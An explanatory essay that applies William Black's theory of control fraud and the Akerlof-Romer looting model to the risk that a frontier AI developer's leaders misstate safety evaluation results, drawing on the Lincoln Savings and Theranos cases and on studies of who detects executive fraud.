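# Control fraud and AI safety claims: how a frontier developer's leaders could misrepresent its safety evaluations, and which checks would detect it

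## What control fraud is and what a safety evaluation claims

Control fraud is fraud in which the people who run an organisation use the organisation itself to deceive. William K. Black, an American criminologist and former federal financial regulator, developed the idea to explain why many savings and loans failed in the 1980s. These were US lenders that used savers' federally insured deposits mostly to finance home mortgages. Black has since applied the same model to Enron and to the mortgage lenders of the 2000s.

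A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, also makes statements that outsiders take largely on trust. It tests its own models for dangerous abilities and reports the results publicly. Its senior leaders (the chief executive and the few others who can hire, fire, set budgets and approve releases) have authority over the people who do the testing. So it is reasonable to ask whether the theory of control fraud, which was based on failed lenders, applies to a developer whose leaders misstate the results.

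### Where the idea comes from

A control fraud is a seemingly respectable organisation that the person in control, typically the chief executive, uses as a "weapon" to cheat others. Black (2010) gave a similar definition in his *Testimony before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, the body that investigated the 2008 crash. His 2005 book, *The Best Way to Rob a Bank is to Own One*, adds that the company is a shield, because it makes the fraud hard to detect and punish. Black defines fraud as theft by deception, in which the fraudster creates trust and then exploits it.

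He took the image of the weapon from Wheeler and Rothman's *The Organization as Weapon in White-Collar Crime* (1982). They examined probation officers' reports on offenders convicted in US federal courts of eight white-collar crimes in the fiscal years 1976 to 1978. They sorted the offenders by whether they had acted as private individuals, had used their job, or had used both a job and a formal organisation. For the four crimes that were reasonably common in all three groups, the median takings were $5,279 for individuals, $17,106 for those who used a job and $117,392 for those who also used an organisation. The organisational schemes also lasted longer, about 27 months on average against 15 for individuals.

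Part of the reason is scale. One man in the sample used the same phony tax returns to get $10,000 from a bank on a personal loan application and $150,000 from the same bank on a business one. Wheeler and Rothman also suspected that people think of organisations as more solid than individuals and so check them less. Their data cover only offenders who got caught, and prosecutors may pursue organisational cases only when the sums are large. They concede this but doubt that it explains a gap this wide. A larger limitation here is that their "organisations" include partnerships and family businesses. The figures are decent evidence that an organisation helps a fraudster, but they don't show what a chief executive in particular can do, which was Black's contribution.

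### How it differs from embezzlement and ordinary misconduct

In *The Economics of Control Fraud*, the economist Robert Prasch (2014) distinguishes control fraud from embezzlement by who controls the means of detection. A chief executive appoints the inspectors, whereas an embezzling cashier works under audits and surprise inspections that somebody else designed. The cashier can deflect attention, often by outperforming colleagues, but can't abolish the inspections.

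Ordinary corporate misconduct is harder to separate from control fraud. The textbook contrast is between embezzlement, where an individual gains at the company's expense, and price fixing, where the company gains whether or not any individual does. Wheeler and Rothman thought this a poor test because individuals and their firms often profit together. Prasch reserves the term "control fraud" for executives who defraud their own firm, and puts firms that cheat their customers in a separate category. Black uses the term more broadly, and in the 2010 testimony he describes sellers who hide defects in their goods as "anti-consumer control frauds".

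The choice of definition matters here because leaders who misdescribed a model's safety would be hiding a product defect, and might not take any money from the company. That counts as control fraud in Black's usage but not in Prasch's. Black's wider sense is more useful for AI, provided it keeps Prasch's condition that the people directing the deception also control the checks that could detect it. Under that definition, a sloppy test is not control fraud, and neither is a middle manager shading a result to protect a bonus.

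### What the chief executive can do that nobody else can

Black's lists vary from one text to the next, but put together they give the chief executive five advantages.

The most basic is authority over the people who check. Black (2009), in *The Disastrous Unexpected Consequences of Private Compensation Reforms*, counts roughly a dozen overlapping controls at a large lender, from the loan officer's supervisor and the internal auditor up to the board, with outside auditors and rating agencies beyond. All of these must fail at once for the lender to make tens of thousands of bad loans, and Black puts the odds of them failing independently for five years at essentially zero. He suggests that the common cause is the executive who can hire, fire, transfer and set pay. That executive doesn't have to tell employees to commit fraud, because they can see from the bonus formula what will be rewarded.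 The argument is a good case against coincidence, but a weaker one against shared enthusiasm. In a boom, a dozen checks can fail together because everyone at the lender believes the same wrong thing, without anyone at the top intending it.

Next, the executive can obtain a clean opinion, which is an auditor's statement, without reservations, that the accounts present the firm fairly. Black writes in the book that every savings and loan control fraud got at least one clean opinion from a top-tier audit firm, and that most got them for years. The executive wants a famous auditor because its reputation "helps deceive creditors and shareholders", as Black explains in a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Control Fraud*.

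The executive also chooses what the firm buys, and can pick assets that, unlike listed shares, have no public price. For a half-built office block, the firm reports a value estimated by an appraiser it picks itself. Two friendly companies can also sell each other property at inflated prices. Accountants regard a sale between independent parties as the best evidence of value, so a staged sale that passes for one lets a company document a profit when it has actually made a loss.

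The executives then take the money out as salary, bonuses and stock options, which look normal and which the fictional profits appear to justify. Wiring cash to an offshore account would guarantee detection, and according to Black no savings and loan control fraud did this. Most of the executives whom prosecutors did convict had grown greedy and begun taking money through "straw" borrowers, people who borrowed on their behalf.

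Lastly, the executive can use the company's resources to influence its regulators, through political contributions, friendly economic studies and lawsuits. Black's main example comes from his own experience. According to *Prepared Testimony of William K. Black* (2012), Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln Savings in California, sued him for $400 million, and Lincoln twice hired private detectives to investigate him. Black is a party to the dispute and writes about Keating with open contempt, so it helps that a federal judge also examined Lincoln.

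Keating's holding company, American Continental, bought Lincoln in 1984. Regulators seized Lincoln in 1989, and the owners sued to get it back. In *Lincoln Savings & Loan Ass'n v. Wall* (1990), Judge Sporkin examined, among other deals, the sale of 1,000 acres of raw land outside Phoenix for $14 million to a buyer with a net worth of $31,000. Lincoln booked an $11 million gain and passed $4.4 million to American Continental as its share of "taxes", though Lincoln owed essentially none. Sporkin traced the buyer's down payment back to Lincoln. Ten sales in the same development produced $82 million of reported income and little if any cash. He also found that Keating's side had delayed the regulators by making records difficult for examiners to obtain and by threatening lawsuits.

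The owners replied that the deals were proper, that their independent auditors supported the accounting, and that the seizure had caused the crisis. Sporkin rejected all of this and called the conduct looting, but he was ruling in a civil case about the seizure. In the criminal cases, juries convicted Keating in state and federal court, but judges later threw out both sets of convictions. He then pleaded guilty to three counts of wire fraud and one of bankruptcy fraud (Los Angeles Times, *Keating's State Convictions Won't Get Reinstated*). Under the plea agreement, the racketeering, bank fraud and securities fraud charges were dropped (Los Angeles Times, 1999). State prosecutors withdrew their charges the next year (GlobeSt, *Keating Walks Free From Courtroom*, 2000).

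### Why the firm can fail and the scheme succeed

Black argues that executives can get rich from a fraud that destroys their own company, because they collect their bonuses before the losses appear. He describes a fraudulent lender as doing four things: growing extremely fast, lending at high rates to people who probably can't repay, borrowing heavily, and setting aside far too little for losses. The lender records high interest and fees as profit straight away and pays bonuses on that profit, while the defaults arrive later. The executives already have their money when the lender collapses, which is why Black writes that "the failure of the firm is not a failure of the fraud scheme". The economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer had made the same case in their 1993 paper *Looting*.

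The person who controls a firm can gain far less from a fraud than the firm loses. The federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, found in its *Final Decision and Order* (1993) that two transactions had brought Keating $1.65 million for his shares and $700,000 in tax savings, and had cost Lincoln more than $36 million. He gained about six cents for each dollar Lincoln lost. Keating declined to testify in that proceeding and presented no evidence. The regulator estimated the cost of Lincoln's whole failure to taxpayers at $2.6 billion; the Los Angeles Times later gave $3.4 billion.

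Looting is still not a good plan. Keating served nearly five years in prison and owed investors $1.5 billion in damages, and Sporkin admitted that he could not discern why the company's officials had acted as they did. The timing argument shows only that a chief executive's interest in protecting her company is weak evidence that she hasn't lied, and that the company's survival or collapse doesn't settle the question either.

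### How a developer arrives at a safety claim

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. A safety claim is a statement to outsiders based on such tests.

Suppose a developer worries that a person with modest skills will use its model to break into well-defended computer networks. Its staff build a test with forty simulated networks, each with a file behind its defences that the model tries to fetch. The model scores six out of forty. Staff then compare the score with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the developer's own safety framework requires further action. The framework is a published document that sets out which test results call for which safeguards. Staff report their reading of the score, senior leaders sign off on the release, and the company publishes a system card, the document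 that accompanies a model and reports its testing. Most outsiders take away a single phrase from the card, such as "below the high-risk threshold".

OpenAI's rules are a real example of these steps. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee provides oversight. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the document, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber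 Threshold* (2026). Anthropic and Google also publish frameworks.

The score is a number, but the threshold is described in words, so a person must decide whether the score meets it. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the High threshold for cyberattacks "sounds pretty vague" and that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model, it cited test results "in addition to expert assessments". In that case the company chose the reading that required more of it, but a dishonest leader could use the same discretion to choose the one that required less.

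A developer that reports a model as "below the threshold" is also claiming that it looked for a dangerous ability and did not find enough of it. A low score can mean that the model is harmless or that the test was too weak to reveal the danger. Readers of a system card see the score and some description of the test, but they usually cannot repeat the test on the version of the model that the company examined.

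People still base decisions on these claims. Directors use them to decide whether to release a model, banks and hospitals to decide which systems and records it can access, and officials to decide whether to ask for more testing. Investors and insurers use them to estimate what an accident might cost. A material misstatement is a false statement or omission large enough to change what a reasonable reader would do. Reporting that a model succeeded in six of forty attempts when it succeeded in seven would probably not be material, but omitting a second run in which it succeeded in thirty would be material.

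At OpenAI, the advisers work for the company, and its leadership can overrule them. Many honest companies run this way, so the arrangement isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But it protects outsiders only while the leaders want to know the truth and are willing to publish it. The question is which checks still work if the person in charge is the one deceiving outsiders.

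## Judging whether a frontier AI developer fits the model

A false line in a system card isn't enough to make its publisher a control fraud. With lenders, Black looks for markers that an honest firm has no reason to produce. One is pressure on appraisers to inflate property values, because an honest lender that overvalues its own collateral only hurts itself. Safety evaluation has no marker that clear, so anyone judging an AI developer has to go back to the definition. Black's definition, together with the condition from Prasch that the deceivers control the checks, gives a test with five parts:

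1. The statement was materially false.
2. Senior leaders knew that it was false.
3. They directed the deception.
4. They gained from it.
5. They disabled the checks that could have exposed it, or used those checks as cover.

### What is left when one part fails

The developer with the forty simulated networks might report the run with six successes in its system card but leave out the run with thirty. A journalist might then learn of the omitted run.

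The card may still not be materially false. If an engineer left the passwords in the second test by mistake, the thirty successes are weak evidence about the model, and the company can be faulted at most for not adding a note.

The omission may also matter without the leaders having known that the card was wrong. If staff mislaid the second result, that is error. If the leaders saw it and sincerely took it for a fluke, that is optimism. If they never asked how many runs there had been, when any careful company would have, that is negligence. A leader who suspects that a bad result exists and makes sure not to see it is harder to classify. Black describes firms that bought risky mortgages on a "don't ask; don't tell" basis because the bad ones paid a higher yield. Deliberately avoiding a result is closer to knowledge than to negligence, since people rarely do so unless they have some idea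 what it shows.

The head of testing may have hidden the second run to meet a release date and told the leaders that all was well. That would be misconduct by a subordinate, like that of the middle manager in Prasch who under-reports his unit's profits to the firm's accountants and keeps the difference. The leaders would be among the deceived, but they would become complicit if they found out and said nothing. Anyone who alleges that the leaders directed the head of testing through a bonus tied to the release date needs the terms of the bonus as well as the missing run.

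In Black's wider sense of control fraud, the leaders' gain can be a funding round, a higher price for shares they hold, or keeping their jobs. A leader who leaves out the second run because a government asked her to keep a weakness secret has misled her readers without stealing from them.

Finally, suppose the chief executive tells an interviewer that the model is harmless while both runs are posted on the company's website. She has lied, but anyone can correct her. The lie becomes control fraud if she orders the second run deleted, moves the person who ran it to another job, or shows an outside evaluator only the first run and then cites the evaluator's approval.

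An outsider can usually establish that a claim was false long before establishing the other elements of control fraud, and can fairly call it false at that point. Calling it fraud requires evidence about what particular people knew and did.

### When looting pays

*Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) explains why an owner would wreck her own firm. She compares V, what the firm is worth to her if she runs it honestly, with M, the most she can take out of it now. If M is smaller than V, she does best by running the firm well. If M is larger, she borrows enough to pay herself M, knowing that the firm will default.

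Their full model follows a lender over two years. The owner puts in some of her own money, takes deposits of L and buys assets that pay p₁ after one year and p₂ after two. Interest rates in the two years are r₁ and r₂. In first-year money, the firm run honestly is worth

V = p₁ + p₂/(1 + r₂) − (1 + r₁)L

for whichever assets make this largest. Dividends drop out of the formula, because a dollar that the owner takes in the first year costs her a dollar plus interest in the second. Limited liability breaks that link. Her final payment can't fall below zero, so if she has already taken out more than the firm is worth, the loss goes to the government that guaranteed the deposits. Her payoff is therefore the larger of V and M. M also depends on which assets the firm holds, so an owner who has decided to loot will buy whatever raises M, even assets that are certain to lose money.

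Most of the looting that Akerlof and Romer describe was illegal, so they add a quantity of fraud, F. More fraud increases what the owner can extract, but it also increases C(F), the expected cost of prosecution, lawsuits and a ruined reputation. With A standing for the assets, she loots when

M(A, F) − C(F) > V

Ignoring interest, suppose the owner of a lender puts in $4 million, takes $96 million of deposits and lends out the whole $100 million. Good loans bring back $102 million, which leaves her $6 million after she repays the depositors. Bad construction loans bring back only $70 million in all, but the borrowers pay the first year's interest out of money the lender advanced to them, so the lender can book an $11 million profit, which she pays to herself. If the expected legal cost is $3 million, looting is worth $8 million to her, $2 million more than honest lending, so she loots. That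 leaves $59 million to repay $96 million of deposits, and the government covers the missing $37 million at taxpayers' expense. If the expected legal cost were $6 million, looting would be worth only $5 million and she would lend honestly.

Akerlof and Romer dispute the explanation most other economists had given for the savings and loan failures, that owners were gambling, taking wild risks because the government would cover the losses. They argue that a gambler wants to win, so she still cares whether her borrowers can repay. But many of the failed lenders kept no proper loan records, and some didn't even have borrowers fill out applications. Those owners behaved as if others would bear the losses, which Akerlof and Romer say was correct.

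### What carries over to an AI developer

*Looting* is about insured lenders and similar firms, so this subsection applies it to AI developers by analogy and does not report findings. In this analogy, the dividend corresponds to what leaders might gain by declaring a model below a threshold: an earlier launch, a funding round on better terms, or a chance to sell their own shares before anyone learns otherwise. The public takes the place of the deposit insurer.

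The assumption that others bear the loss fits AI developers well. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer first, and the developer pays only if someone traces the attack to the model and wins in court. Black makes the same point about toxic waste in *How Trust is Abused in Free Markets*. Dumping it in a rural river is cheaper than disposing of it properly, so without enforcement the dumpers can undercut honest competitors and drive them out. Testing and safeguards also take money and time, so a developer that skimps on them and hides the results could launch ahead of a rival that did the work.

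In the looting model, the lender is sure to fail, and its owner prefers that outcome. This certainty carries over poorly to AI developers. An AI model that scored thirty out of forty may never cause a disaster, and a leader who hides the score presumably hopes it won't. She is gambling, and unlike a looter she still has some reason to care how dangerous the AI model is, partly because she lives among the people it might harm.

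A looter gives up V to get M, but a developer's leader whose lie goes undiscovered gets the early launch and keeps a healthy firm. She benefits from lying roughly when G > q(P + S), where G is the extra gain, q the chance of exposure, P the penalty and S the value of the stake she would lose. A founder who has just sold most of her shares has much less to lose than one with a large unsold holding, so it is worth checking whether leaders sold shares around the time of a safety claim.

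The lender's role also differs for an AI developer. Akerlof and Romer concede that private lenders won't keep lending on terms that let borrowers exploit them, so their model needs a government, which can keep making bad loans because it can tax. If an AI developer depends on private investors, those investors have a reason to check on it. But they have most reason to check whether the product will sell, and a danger to strangers may hardly affect the share price.

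The model also assumes that the owner and the manager want the same thing. This was true of many of the worst lenders after regulators in the 1980s allowed one person or parent company to own a savings and loan outright. Where ownership was widely spread, managers who wanted to keep their jobs and reputations mostly didn't loot. Whether an AI developer fits the model therefore depends partly on who holds the votes and whether anyone can dismiss the chief executive.

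### Frauds about a product

Black's *My Class, right or wrong* sorts control frauds by their main intended victims. Accounting frauds, which target creditors and shareholders, are only one type. Others target employees, for example through unpaid wages or unlawfully dangerous workplaces, or the general public, for example through tax fraud or illegal dumping. Anti-customer frauds deceive buyers about the quality, quantity or safety of what they are buying. A false claim about an AI model's safety could be a fraud against both customers and the public, because it misleads the companies that buy access and endangers people who have never used the model.

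Black's examples of anti-customer fraud include counterfeit infant formula that killed six babies and put 300,000 in hospital, defective body armour for soldiers, and homes with false certificates of earthquake resistance. The homes are the closest parallel to a safety evaluation, because the buyer relies on a certificate and can't test the building until there is an earthquake. Black mentions these cases in passing and doesn't show that a chief executive directed each one. They show that such frauds happen and can kill, but not how often the chief executive is responsible.

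Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, left a much fuller record. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her partner for much of that time, was its president and chief operating officer. They claimed that Theranos could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of finger-prick blood. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the federal appeals ruling in the case, records that Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only twelve of them on its own machine, the Edison. It ran other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

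Holmes and Balwani concealed this from investors. At demonstrations, guests gave blood and sat in a room with a Theranos device that seemed to be processing it. The device was running a dummy program, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes admitted that she had put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised the technology. She told the pharmacy chain Walgreens that the reports were the drug companies' independent validation, but representatives of those companies testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor approved the use of their logos. In November 2013 Theranos had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him Theranos had $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense.

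Theranos's Edison machine kept failing quality controls, in which staff run a sample with a known value to see whether the machine gets the right answer. Erika Cheung, an employee, said it failed about one in four. US laboratories must also pass proficiency tests, an outside check on their accuracy. Theranos ran those tests on other companies' machines while it ran patients' samples on its own machines. According to the broadcaster KQED, another employee, Tyler Shultz, told a newspaper that the company routinely dropped outlying values from its validation reports.

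Shultz complained to Holmes, who referred him to a vice-president. He then complained to New York State under an alias. He said Theranos responded by accusing him of leaking trade secrets, sending lawyers to press him for other whistleblowers' names and hiring private investigators to follow him. The trade publication MassDevice reports that he and Cheung also warned his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. When nothing changed, Cheung resigned, reported the laboratory to federal regulators and later spoke to the reporter John Carreyrou. The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* made the doubts public in 2015. BioPharma Dive noted at the time that Theranos strongly disputed the former employees' complaints.

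Federal inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015 and found that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the data and told Holmes that the Edison seemed never to have worked properly. She blamed how the laboratory had been run, and he testified that he found this unconvincing.

Holmes and Balwani had separate trials. Her jury convicted her on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on four concerning patients and couldn't agree on three more. His jury convicted him on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes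 applied to have her sentence commuted (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026) and is reportedly due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

Theranos's fraud on investors meets all five parts of the test. The statements were false, Holmes and Balwani knew it, and Holmes applied the logos herself. The money came when the company had less than eight weeks of cash left at its fastest rate of spending. Theranos undermined the checks by presenting other machines' results as its own in demonstrations and proficiency tests, and when staff objected, its leaders said they were wrong or shifted the blame elsewhere.

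A false safety claim about an AI model is harder to discover than a wrong Theranos blood test, because a patient can take another test. One Theranos patient learned from two further tests that her positive HIV result was wrong. A hospital that relies on a claim that an AI model can't break into networks has no such second test, and may learn that the claim is false only from an attack.

### How well the comparison holds

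A frontier AI developer most resembles the control fraud model in that insiders decide what the evaluation results mean. When a safety threshold is written in words rather than numbers, the developer's leaders have discretion over whether a result crosses it, much as looters had discretion in valuing half-finished buildings.

The same looseness makes deception harder to prove. Accounting rules require a lender to set aside money for the losses it should expect, so an investigator can compare what it set aside with what it should have. Safety evaluation has no such settled rules. Two honest teams can get different scores from the same model because one gave it better tools or more attempts. A leader who publishes the lower score can truthfully say that experts disagree. An investigator will therefore seldom be able to prove that a claim of "below the threshold" was false, and will do better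 to check the facts behind the claim, such as how many runs staff did, which version of the model they tested and which results they left out.

Another similarity is that the people doing the checking depend on the leadership. Black quotes a speech from 2000 in which the head of internal audit at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, told his auditors that 6.46, the earnings-per-share figure that triggered bonuses, should be "branded in your brains". He reminded them that they all had "a lot of money riding on it". The speech shows that the auditors had a financial stake in the figures they were supposed to check, though it doesn't prove that any of them misreported anything. Safety staff who own shares in their employer have the same kind of stake. It doesn't silence everyone, as Cheung and Shultz showed, but both were junior employees and it took outsiders to act on what they said.

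A more serious objection is that AI leaders may believe what they publish. After years of work on a model, they may think that a frightening score came from a badly designed test, and sometimes they will be right. If they sincerely believe their claim, the second part of the test for fraud fails, even if the claim is wrong. Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, but how leaders handle an unwelcome result offers some evidence. Deleting the result makes their sincerity much harder to believe, because leaders who thought it was a fluke could have had staff repeat the test and published both scores.

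AI developers also publish alarming findings about their own models, which a fraudulent firm would seem unlikely to do. OpenAI's admission in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability committed the company to more safeguards, which is real evidence against the comparison, at least for cyber risk. It is weaker evidence of general honesty. Black argues that frauds copy whatever honest firms do to earn trust, from accurate-looking scales to good suits. An alarming result can also advertise how capable a model is. And a firm can treat one group well and another badly. Black's example is the repair chain Meineke, which had every reason not to cheat motorists. A jury found that it had defrauded its franchisees by diverting their advertising fees, although an appeals court reversed the verdict, holding that Meineke owed them no fiduciary duty and that the case should not have been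 a class action. Similarly, a developer that is candid about cyberattacks could still misrepresent its findings on biological weapons.

The best argument against the comparison is that outsiders can test a released model. Depositors at a savings and loan could not inspect its loan files, whereas anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot misbehave and publish the result. Such testing raises the chance of exposure, q, and leaders can't fully control it. But outsiders can test a model only after release, and only in its public version, which may have safeguards that hide what the underlying model can do.

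Detecting fraud also requires people who want to look for it. Before the 2008 crash, an analyst at the rating agency Standard & Poor's asked for the loan files behind a mortgage investment, and a superior told him that the request was "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE", according to Black. A rival agency, Fitch, examined a small sample of files in November 2007 and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one. Fitch needed only the paperwork to find them, but by then the market for those loans had collapsed.

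## What has caught financial fraud by senior executives

Researchers have studied hundreds of exposed corporate frauds to find out who took part and who first raised the alarm. Auditors, whom companies pay to examine their accounts, exposed surprisingly few of them. Employees, journalists and regulators not responsible for policing company accounts exposed more, and roughly half or more of the misconduct at large companies probably never came to light. These studies of financial fraud apply to AI safety claims only by analogy, but they are good evidence on which checks keep working when the person in charge is dishonest.

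### How often the chief executive takes part

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examines companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, accused of falsifying their accounts. COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, commissioned the study. A team read all 1,759 accounting and auditing enforcement releases that the SEC issued from 1998 to 2007 and kept the 347 companies where the SEC alleged a breach of the main antifraud rules, which generally apply only if there was an intent to deceive. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of these cases and the chief financial officer in 65%. It named at least one of the two in 89%, up from 83% in a similar study of 1987 to 1997.

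Most of the companies and people named neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Within two years of the SEC's last release on a case, prosecutors had indicted 21% of the chief executives, and courts had convicted 64% of those indicted. The SEC also has a limited budget and may prefer cases it expects to win. So the 89% applies to the frauds the SEC chose to pursue, and isn't the probability that any particular false statement came from top executives. It is still enough to show that some chief executives get involved despite having a lot to lose.

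The motives the SEC cited most often were meeting earnings forecasts, hiding a worsening financial position, raising the share price, looking stronger before a round of financing, and increasing managers' pay. An AI developer's leaders could misstate a safety evaluation for most of these reasons.

Beasley and colleagues also compared the accused companies with similar companies that the SEC had not accused, and found their boards much alike. Almost every company in both groups had an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts. These committees averaged about three members and met nearly four times a year. The accused companies were somewhat more likely to report deals with their own insiders or affiliates (79% against 71%), but the gap is too small to identify a fraud. An outsider can learn very little about whether an audit committee works from the fact that a board has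 one.

The share of cases involving senior executives is lower in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Owners and executives committed the fraud in only 16% of the 2,402 cases, which respondents investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The two studies count different things. ACFE includes anyone who uses a job to steal from or cheat an employer, even a cashier who takes money from the till, and only 6% of its cases involved false financial statements.

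Frauds by owners and executives were much larger and lasted longer. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible, $125,000 for managers and $50,000 for other employees. The median executive fraud ran for 23 months before detection, and the median employee fraud for eight. The longer duration suggests that executives are better at hiding fraud. The larger losses are weaker evidence of this, because executives also have access to more money. When ACFE asked what weakness had allowed the executives' frauds, respondents most often cited missing controls, then someone overriding existing controls, and then a poor "tone at the top".

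### Who raises the alarm

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) is the best-known study of who exposes large frauds. Its authors, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers there sue almost automatically when a large company's share price drops on bad news, so few big frauds would be missing from the list. Because the list also includes weak cases, the economists kept only suits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, those that had settled for under $3 million, and several other kinds of doubtful case, which left 216.

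For each of the 216 cases, they read about 800 news articles to identify who set the exposure in motion. This wasn't always the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the whistleblower.

In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152. The last column below gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

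| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

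People often quote these percentages as if they covered all the frauds. Measured against the full 216, employees exposed 12% and auditors about 7%.

Some of these figures are less certain than others. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to stay anonymous. Dyck and colleagues identified only five of them directly and inferred the other seventeen from unusually heavy bets against the company in the months before the news broke. The employees' share may be too low, because cases where someone inside the company secretly tipped off a journalist are counted under "media".

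All 216 cases are also alleged frauds. The companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, and Dyck and colleagues say they can't separate deliberate deception from gross negligence or honest mistakes. Their study is therefore evidence of how serious misreporting is discovered, whether or not it was deliberate.

Auditors and the SEC have a legal duty to watch for false accounts, and shareholders have their own money at stake, yet together they exposed only about a fifth of the 152 cases. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of getting information. An employee or an industry regulator can run into a fraud while doing ordinary work, whereas a lawyer or an SEC official has to go looking for it. At one electric utility, for example, an employee came across alleged misconduct by managers while trying to maintain safety standards. The economists estimate that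 access to inside information raised the chance of being the one to expose a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect is not statistically significant when they weight the cases by size, apparently because the rewards for exposing a very large fraud justify the effort of looking for it.

ACFE's cases show the same pattern more strongly. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them, internal audit found 15%, and routine review by managers found 13%. External auditors found about 2%, even though 83% of the organisations had their accounts externally audited. The low figure is partly unfair to auditors, because an audit of the accounts is not designed to catch a clerk who pads expense claims. But that doesn't explain why auditors found only a modest share of the 216 large cases, where the fraud consisted of giving investors false or misleading information.

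Employees provided 55% of the tips in ACFE's data, and customers provided 21%. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal reporting channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32% of cases). That is a sensible way to report a colleague's theft, but it is much less useful when the supervisor's own boss directs the fraud, as Tyler Shultz found at Theranos when he took his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes.

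### What speaking up costs and pays

Employees who expose their company usually suffer for it. Among the employee whistleblowers in the 216 cases who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. Of all the employee whistleblowers, 45% never identified themselves individually. Many whistleblowers told reporters that they wouldn't do it again. These figures may understate the risk, because people who expected the worst treatment presumably kept quiet and so aren't in the data.

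Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can collect between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so this reward is more often available there than in other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample and 14% of the frauds elsewhere. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries, although health care may still be unusual in ways they couldn't measure. The successful claimants in their sample collected $46.7 million on average. By contrast, they found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, affected how often employees came forward.

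Rewards that a company offers its own staff seem less effective. Only 14% of the organisations in ACFE's survey offered them. The median loss at those organisations was $100,000, barely below the $108,000 at organisations without rewards, though their frauds ended sooner, after eight months instead of twelve. One plausible reason for the contrast with statutory rewards is that a chief executive can underfund or abolish an internal scheme but can't cancel a payment required by statute.

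### Why auditors miss it

William Black claims that every savings and loan control fraud obtained a clean audit opinion. The COSO study found much the same across a far wider range of industries. Virtually all of the 347 companies had a clean opinion on their last set of fraudulent accounts. The largest accounting firms audited 79% of these companies and 83% of the comparison companies, so having a large auditor did little to distinguish the two groups.

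A fraud that an auditor stops in its first year may never reach the SEC or the newspapers, and then it won't appear in anyone's sample. Auditors may therefore prevent a good deal of fraud that is missing from these studies. But the clean opinions do show that auditors can approve a company's accounts despite very serious fraud.

Part of the explanation is that an audit attests to the accuracy of accounts "based on information that the company itself provides", as the head of one of the four largest accounting firms told an interviewer. Auditors can confirm a balance with the bank or count the stock themselves, but for much else they depend on managers to hand over the right documents.

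Incentives make this worse, because auditors who expose a fraud often lose the client. Dyck and colleagues found that about 5% of large companies changed auditor in an ordinary year. After a fraud came out, about 15% did if somebody else had exposed it and 50% did if the auditor had. The company initiated most of the changes in this last group, which contains only sixteen auditors. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The economists found no good evidence that auditors who exposed fraud won extra business elsewhere to make up for the lost client.

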